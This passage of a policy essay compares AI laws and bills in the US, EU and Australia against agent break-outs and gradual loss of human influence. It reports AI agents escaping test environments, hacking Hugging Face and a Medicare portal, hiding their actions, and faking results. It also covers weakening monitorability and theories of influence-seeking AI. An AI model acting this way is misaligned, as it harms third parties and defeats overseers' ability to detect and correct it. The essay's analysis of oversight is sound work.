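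Hawley's bills offer a better comparison because the same senator proposed them before and after the break-in. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley introduced a year before the hearing, would create a federal program to test advanced AI. The program would evaluate incidents including loss of control, as well as a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. Hawley's 2026 bill with Murphy concentrates on hacking by agents.

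The later bill's narrower scope closely matches the break-in, which may have influenced it. But the bills' different purposes could also explain the difference, since a testing program can examine many kinds of harm, while a liability law needs to specify who pays for what. Hawley also didn't have to give up the earlier bill to introduce the new one. Blumenthal, who had cosponsored the 2025 bill, urged support for it at the September hearing. On this evidence, the break-in added a narrow proposal without displacing the broader one.

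### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has the clearest connection to earlier legislation. A version dated the day after OpenAI admitted its models' role defines a catastrophe in nearly the same words as California's SB 53 (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). It adds help with a cyber weapon to California's list but keeps the "single incident" requirement, which makes California's definition a poor fit for gradual failures. Trahan later revised the bill, which as of December set no binding federal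 safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement might have kept GPT-5.6 Sol off the market, but it doesn't directly address what a company does with a prototype it never plans to release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, fits the July case better. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a good description of what happened to Hugging Face. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government could investigate without waiting for an invitation.

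| Proposal | Main requirement | Feature of the July case it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A shutdown capability and incident reports | Agents hiding their actions |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | Standards for identifying agents | Five days before OpenAI named its models as the cause |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Liability for hacking by agents | The break-in |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | None in particular |
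| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | None in particular |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators inside companies and liability to third parties | The break-in and the limited outside investigation |

Evaluators who work inside a company every day have the best chance of noticing oversight erosion there. They could see whether employees were investigating warnings or just closing them. But they would see little of what happened at the company's customers. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

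### Australia and the European Union

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

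Robodebt harmed far more Australians than the Medicare breach did, but the government took about four years to concede that the program was unlawful. Officials had an obvious foreign company to blame for the breach, whereas Robodebt was the government's own program. That difference may explain the faster reaction to the breach at least as well as its suddenness does. A reporting law could address delays like the three months it took to tell the government, whether or not an incident causes much damage.

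Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. Legislators had good reasons to protect testing, but the danger in the July case began in a test.

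### Doubts about "rogue" AI

On September 14, two months after the break-in, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On September 29, after more disclosures, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump described as "morally binding". Trump announced a federal AI task force in October and told reporters in early November, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

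Trump's tone changed more than the policy did. The incidents may have contributed to the change in tone, but the midterm elections, in which AI was a prominent issue, may have contributed too. He may also take the danger more seriously without accepting that it calls for a binding law.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) raises a different objection, that the word "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures other important issues. In one incident Moody describes, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before disclosing it. Calling the agents rogue makes them sound solely responsible, when people at the company also decided when to let a test continue and when to tell the public.

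This affects the choice of remedy. An off switch is the natural remedy for a disobedient machine, but if people ignored a warning or kept an incident quiet, staffing, training and disclosure are at least as important. Moody's objection to the word doesn't mean the danger is imaginary, and the same article reports growing concern among researchers.

The day before the Senate hearing, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, made a related argument in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), calling on the government to evaluate "systemic failures" as a step toward meaningful regulation. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wanted independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access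 to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

This approach worked reasonably well after the Patriot shootdowns. An inquiry into the July break-in could ask why the on-call staff let the test continue, how many similar warnings they had seen and whether anyone had time to read the agents' messages.

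The Kill Switch Act would preserve some of the evidence for such an inquiry. A company under an emergency order would have to keep the model's weights and operating data, and the government would have to report to Congress on the incident. But under the bill, public records laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit, so outside researchers would still depend on what the company or the government chose to release.

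## Where gradual failures stand in law by December 2026

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could start with a date, a victim and a set of logs. Researchers who write about gradual failure think some of the worst outcomes might leave investigators with none of these. Paul Christiano, Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote the best-known accounts, and they disagree about whether a slow failure has to end in a visible disaster.

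### Christiano's whimper and bang

*What failure looks like*, written by the AI researcher Christiano in 2019, offers an alternative to the usual picture of a malicious machine that suddenly overpowers everyone. It starts by arguing that machine learning, because it relies heavily on trial and error, widens the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and hard-to-measure ones. For example, a campaign can learn by trial and error how to win someone's vote, because it can count the votes, but it can't learn that way how to help the person work out which candidate would be good for the country.

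Companies, police forces and legislatures would then get much better at hitting targets that only stand in for what people want. For a while, people would notice when the targets differed from what they wanted and correct them. As the systems grew more complex, people would need AI to make these corrections too, and that AI would have targets of its own. A police force might make people feel safe by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may be no single point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

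The second half of Christiano's account ends with a "bang". Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence, since performing well would help them gain it. Such systems would behave helpfully until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster made recovery impossible, and then many would fail at once. Christiano doesn't claim to know how common such systems would be.

Christiano also predicts that governments may not respond until they get "a clear warning shot", and that fixing small failures promptly could prevent the medium-sized ones that would provide it. The July break-in was a much stronger warning about the bang than about the whimper, in which AI systems mostly do what their owners ask.

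One objection is that the early stages look like ordinary corporate lobbying or bureaucratic self-interest, which societies have survived. Christiano accepts the resemblance but expects AI to keep improving at manipulation after human reasoning can no longer keep up. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he added that delegation becomes hard to reverse because once people have handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the system could stop them from trying.

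### Kulveit and colleagues' six steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a failure that needs no influence-seeking AI at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work.
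3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behavior, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People eventually can't command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

The dependence on work is the least familiar part. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes from AI companies, it would have less reason to, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens.

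Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but matter less and less to what the economy does, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford basic needs. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity. They also warn that a remedy in one system can create a weakness in another. If the state supports everyone whose job has disappeared, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

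*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax those at more than 50 percent. The article considers it more likely that a few people would hold extreme power. It guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

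This objection affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. Most people would lose their influence whether it went to machines or to a few hundred owners. But antitrust and tax law could address concentrated ownership, while limits on what AI may decide would do little about it.

The same article argues that a slow problem leaves time to respond, possibly with the help of AI, so it makes sense to wait until the problem is better understood. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a reason not to wait. In its formal model, the gains from trading with people fall to zero as AI stops depending on them. Laws that still bind after people lose their bargaining power would protect them, but people would presumably have to pass those laws before losing it. The model assumes that the AI doesn't care about people, which is the point optimists dispute.

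*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, raises the simpler objection that people will keep the power to vote and could ban AI from critical sectors or require licenses. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to survive, but fear that the important decisions would be made elsewhere.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide toward disaster without resisting. In their accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real people organize, strike, vote and change their minds. Robodebt supports both sides, since its victims protested early but the program continued for years.

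### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The decisive route is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could otherwise have survived triggers its collapse.

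In Kasirzadeh's example, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and violations of rights have weakened societies by 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people distrust official information, and governments can't coordinate a response. Because this gradual failure ends in a sudden one, officials investigating it would have an obvious reference case. They might respond with a law on the security of power grids, which would not address the distrust or the fragile markets.

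Kasirzadeh answers two objections. To the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weak evidence that recovery could become impossible, since most economies recovered. The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this as a reason to build better monitoring, but admits that researchers still need ways to tell when the harms are approaching a dangerous level.

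The two routes need different institutions. Kasirzadeh would use central controls like those on nuclear weapons against decisive risks. For accumulative risks, regulators in each sector would share data, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

### How often people miss a machine's mistakes

Evidence for these long-term accounts is necessarily indirect, but researchers have measured some of the smaller steps. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched the gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that usually alerted them to problems. When the aid gave no alert, the students who had it noticed 59 percent of the problems, while students without an aid noticed 97 percent of the same problems.

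Professionals are also vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group was right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still dropped from 82 percent to 46 percent.

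Both experiments measured automation bias over a short period. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, comes closer to measuring oversight erosion. Before four clinics introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4 percent. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so changes in patients or workload could also explain the drop.

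The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy. According to the report, evidence that relying on AI weakens critical thinking is still early. That seems right, because although automation bias is well established, there is much less evidence on how relying on software for ten years affects an office.

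### Models that are harder to monitor

AI companies increasingly use software to check other software. They typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make such checks possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's May report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, had predicted a decline, based partly on 25 expert interviews. The December findings are stronger evidence because they come from tests of the models themselves. But they concern what a monitor can catch, and staff may not act on an alert. OpenAI's monitor raised one on June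 27, and the staff let the test continue.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked their systems down after the summer's break-outs, but that the ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) add that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A liability law like the one Senator Hawley wants would be harder to apply if no one could reconstruct what an agent had done.

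### Teams in which nobody checks

Checking can also fail because everyone leaves it to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95 percent of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient.

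The goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those patients and no one else would have spent an average of $1,445 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They ran each setup about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

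In a second task, the agents built a news recommender, and the articles that drew the most views were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A regulator who tested only single agents could not have predicted either result.

The researchers then checked whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, the single agent had an advantage of about 24 points. Those three behaviors explained 84 percent of that advantage, leaving about 4 points. Agents in teams often stuck to their own part of the program, even when they could see that the whole was dangerous.

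Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasized safety. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

The study covered only Anthropic's models and relied on another AI to classify the agents' behavior, and its explanation worked less well for the news recommender. The study also didn't test people, although the idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on human bystanders. If offices behave similarly, a law that names one person with the power to stop a system may achieve more than a law that asks all employees to be careful.

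### Five failures in six legal texts

The table shows how far the legal texts cover each of five failures. "Covered" means a clause names the failure or plainly includes it, and "partly" means the clause leaves out important forms of it. Neither label measures how well the clause would work.

| Text | Break-out or attack | Mass-casualty misuse | Deception of overseers | Automation bias | Gradual loss of human influence |
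|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Partly: Article 55, but research may be exempt | Covered: Article 55 and the code's weapons risk | Covered: the code's loss-of-control risk | Covered: Article 14, from December 2027 | Partly: "systemic risk" in Article 3, and Article 27 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Partly: "critical safety incident", usually with an injury | Covered: "catastrophic risk" | Partly: only if catastrophe becomes more likely | Absent | Absent: "single incident" |
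| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Partly: "loss-of-control scenario", but not in structured testing | Partly: deaths from "unintended conduct" | Covered: concealment clause, outside structured testing | Absent | Partly: drifting goals of a model, but not of an institution |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (bill) | Covered: loss of control | Covered: weaponization by adversaries | Covered: "scheming behavior" | Absent | Partly: "significant erosion" of liberties, competition and labor markets |
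| Pentagon directive 3000.09 | Partly: design and testing rules, for weapons only | Absent | Absent | Partly: training and readable controls | Absent |

California's law covers deception slightly more broadly than its definition of an incident does. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also regularly send summaries of those risks to the state. Both duties apply before anyone is hurt, but only to catastrophic risks.

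The table leaves out the three larger proposals in Congress because much of their coverage would depend on what a new regulator decided to evaluate. California's chatbot law addresses a gradual harm by requiring reminders to take a break, but it concerns individual children's use of chatbots more than people's influence over institutions.

None of the texts fully covers the gradual loss of human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process involving many AI systems that no single agent causes through one defining event. A law limited to a "single incident" therefore does not cover it.

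### Why automation bias got a clause

Article 14's clause on automation bias came mainly from experts rather than from the Dutch benefits scandal. That is a problem for the easiest explanation of the gaps, which is that gradual failures lack vivid cases.

Most of the texts cover mass-casualty misuse, although legislators had no AI-assisted attack on that scale to cite. They had no identifiable victims either, so the absence of victims can't explain why gradual failures get less coverage. But legislators could easily picture a mass-casualty attack, with help from older cases such as Aum Shinrikyo. A vivid scenario may therefore influence legislators in much the same way as a real case.

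The two gradual failures in the table differ more clearly in how easily they can be measured. A researcher can test for automation bias by giving reviewers wrong answers and counting how many they accept. There is no comparable test for human influence over a society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents it on a scale from 0 to 1, but leaves open how to account for differences between people and which decisions matter. Yet Article 14 sets no numerical limit on automation bias, and the AI Act covers risks to "society as a whole" without a measure for them. Measurement probably helped bring automation bias into the law mainly by settling the definition that drafters used.

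Immature science is a plausible reason for caution. In October 2026 AISI said it wanted to help develop practices that could later inform standards, and was not trying to mandate requirements for developers of the most advanced AI (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). Research on automation bias was decades old when the Commission drafted Article 14, but California legislated on AI deception in 2025, when the science was still young.

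Industry opposition is a better-supported explanation, at least for individual clauses. It is the most likely reason California narrowed its bill and the EU reduced the number of organizations covered by Article 27. The clause on automation bias may have survived because it requires so little. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the bias, but a company doesn't have to show that they catch a certain share of errors or have enough time for each case. Opposition may therefore explain weak clauses better than missing ones.

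Some of the gaps are also smaller than they look, because other laws apply. A doctor who accepts an obviously wrong diagnosis from a computer may be liable for malpractice. Competition law limits the power of large companies, and administrative law eventually stopped Robodebt. But each of these laws covers only part of the problem, and often applies only after the damage is done. Kasirzadeh warns that harms can build up unnoticed between separate systems of risk management.

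A duty needs someone to carry it out, a practical difficulty that the six usual explanations omit. Article 14 applies to the company that makes a high-risk system. If thousands of employers, agencies and voters each hand a few more decisions to AI, there is no obvious company to fine. This difficulty and the lack of a settled definition seem to explain the difference in how the law treats automation bias and the loss of human influence better than the lack of a scandal does. They don't explain why American bills also omit automation bias, since those bills could give hospitals or AI companies the same kind of duty. The bills mostly concern the developers of frontier models, and automation bias usually occurs among the developers' customers.

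### Indicators of drift

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. They admit that it is hard to tell whether AI is helping people or replacing their influence.

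*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes control over AI from control over the things people care about. It cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who describes three ways people could lose power. AI could actively dominate them, make them less able to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. A country could keep the ability to shut down every model and still lose power in the third way.

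Simple counts can mislead even within one office. If reviewers accept 98 percent of a system's recommendations, they may have stopped checking, or the system may be very good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly notes that deferring to AI isn't necessarily a problem.

Planted errors would give a clearer answer. Airports already project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to test whether security staff notice them. A benefits office could plant 50 wrong recommendations every three months. If reviewers caught 45 in the spring and 30 in the fall, a regulator would see a sign of oversight erosion before anyone received a false debt. The office would have to remove the planted errors before they reached a real family. Staff might also learn to recognize the tests, a small-scale version of Christiano's problem of the misleading target.

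### Reviews and near misses

Some laws already require periodic reviews, but these tend not to cover what matters for gradual failures. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. From 2027, a California agency must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The law doesn't require the same review for the definition of "catastrophic risk", which excludes gradual harm. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act required the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices.

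A better review would examine whether people still do the checking that the law assumes. An outsider should carry out this review, whereas organizations do their own assessments under Article 27. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignore them could gain an advantage. That is a serious problem for a whole economy, but it matters less for a benefits office, which has no competitors.

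Near-miss reporting would help with the problem Christiano identified, that small failures caught early don't become warnings. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that lets American pilots and others report safety problems with some protection from penalties. An AI version could collect cases where a nurse rejected a dangerous recommendation at the last moment or a company ignored an alert that turned out to be real. The alert of June 27 would have been useful to other companies even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

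The main weakness of near-miss reporting is that somebody has to notice the near miss. As people check less, reports may fall too, and a regulator could mistake the drop for a sign of safety. Near-miss reports would therefore work best alongside planted errors, because a drop in both the reports and the share of planted errors caught would suggest that people had stopped looking.

### Testing a draft against unlike cases

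Legislators could also require drafters to test a bill against several cases that have little in common. For an AI bill, these might be the Hugging Face break-in, Robodebt, the radiologists' mistakes and an imagined attack with a biological weapon. For each one, the drafters would write down which clause applies, who has a duty and when it begins. If no clause applies, they would have to say whether they left the case out deliberately.

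This would extend the lists of likenesses and differences that Neustadt and May recommended. It would take little effort and wouldn't require agreement on how likely each failure is. If California's drafters had tried it with a version of Robodebt run by a frontier model, they would have noticed the words "single incident" immediately.

California's experience is also a reason not to expect too much. The experts who advised the state examined two cases of slow harm, tobacco and fossil fuels, but the law still limited its disclosure duties to sudden catastrophes. Lawmakers apparently had no duty to check the final wording against the cases in the experts' report. A useful rule would require lawmakers to repeat that check after every major amendment, when a phrase like "course of conduct" is most likely to have been cut.

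Officials could still choose easy cases or explain away every gap, but this would be harder if an opposition member or an independent auditor chose one of the cases. The test would also add pressure to write broad definitions, which can lose a bill support, as Governor Hochul's objections to New York's original bill show. Drafters could avoid this by writing separate duties for separate failures, such as incident reports for break-outs and planted-error tests for offices that rely on AI.
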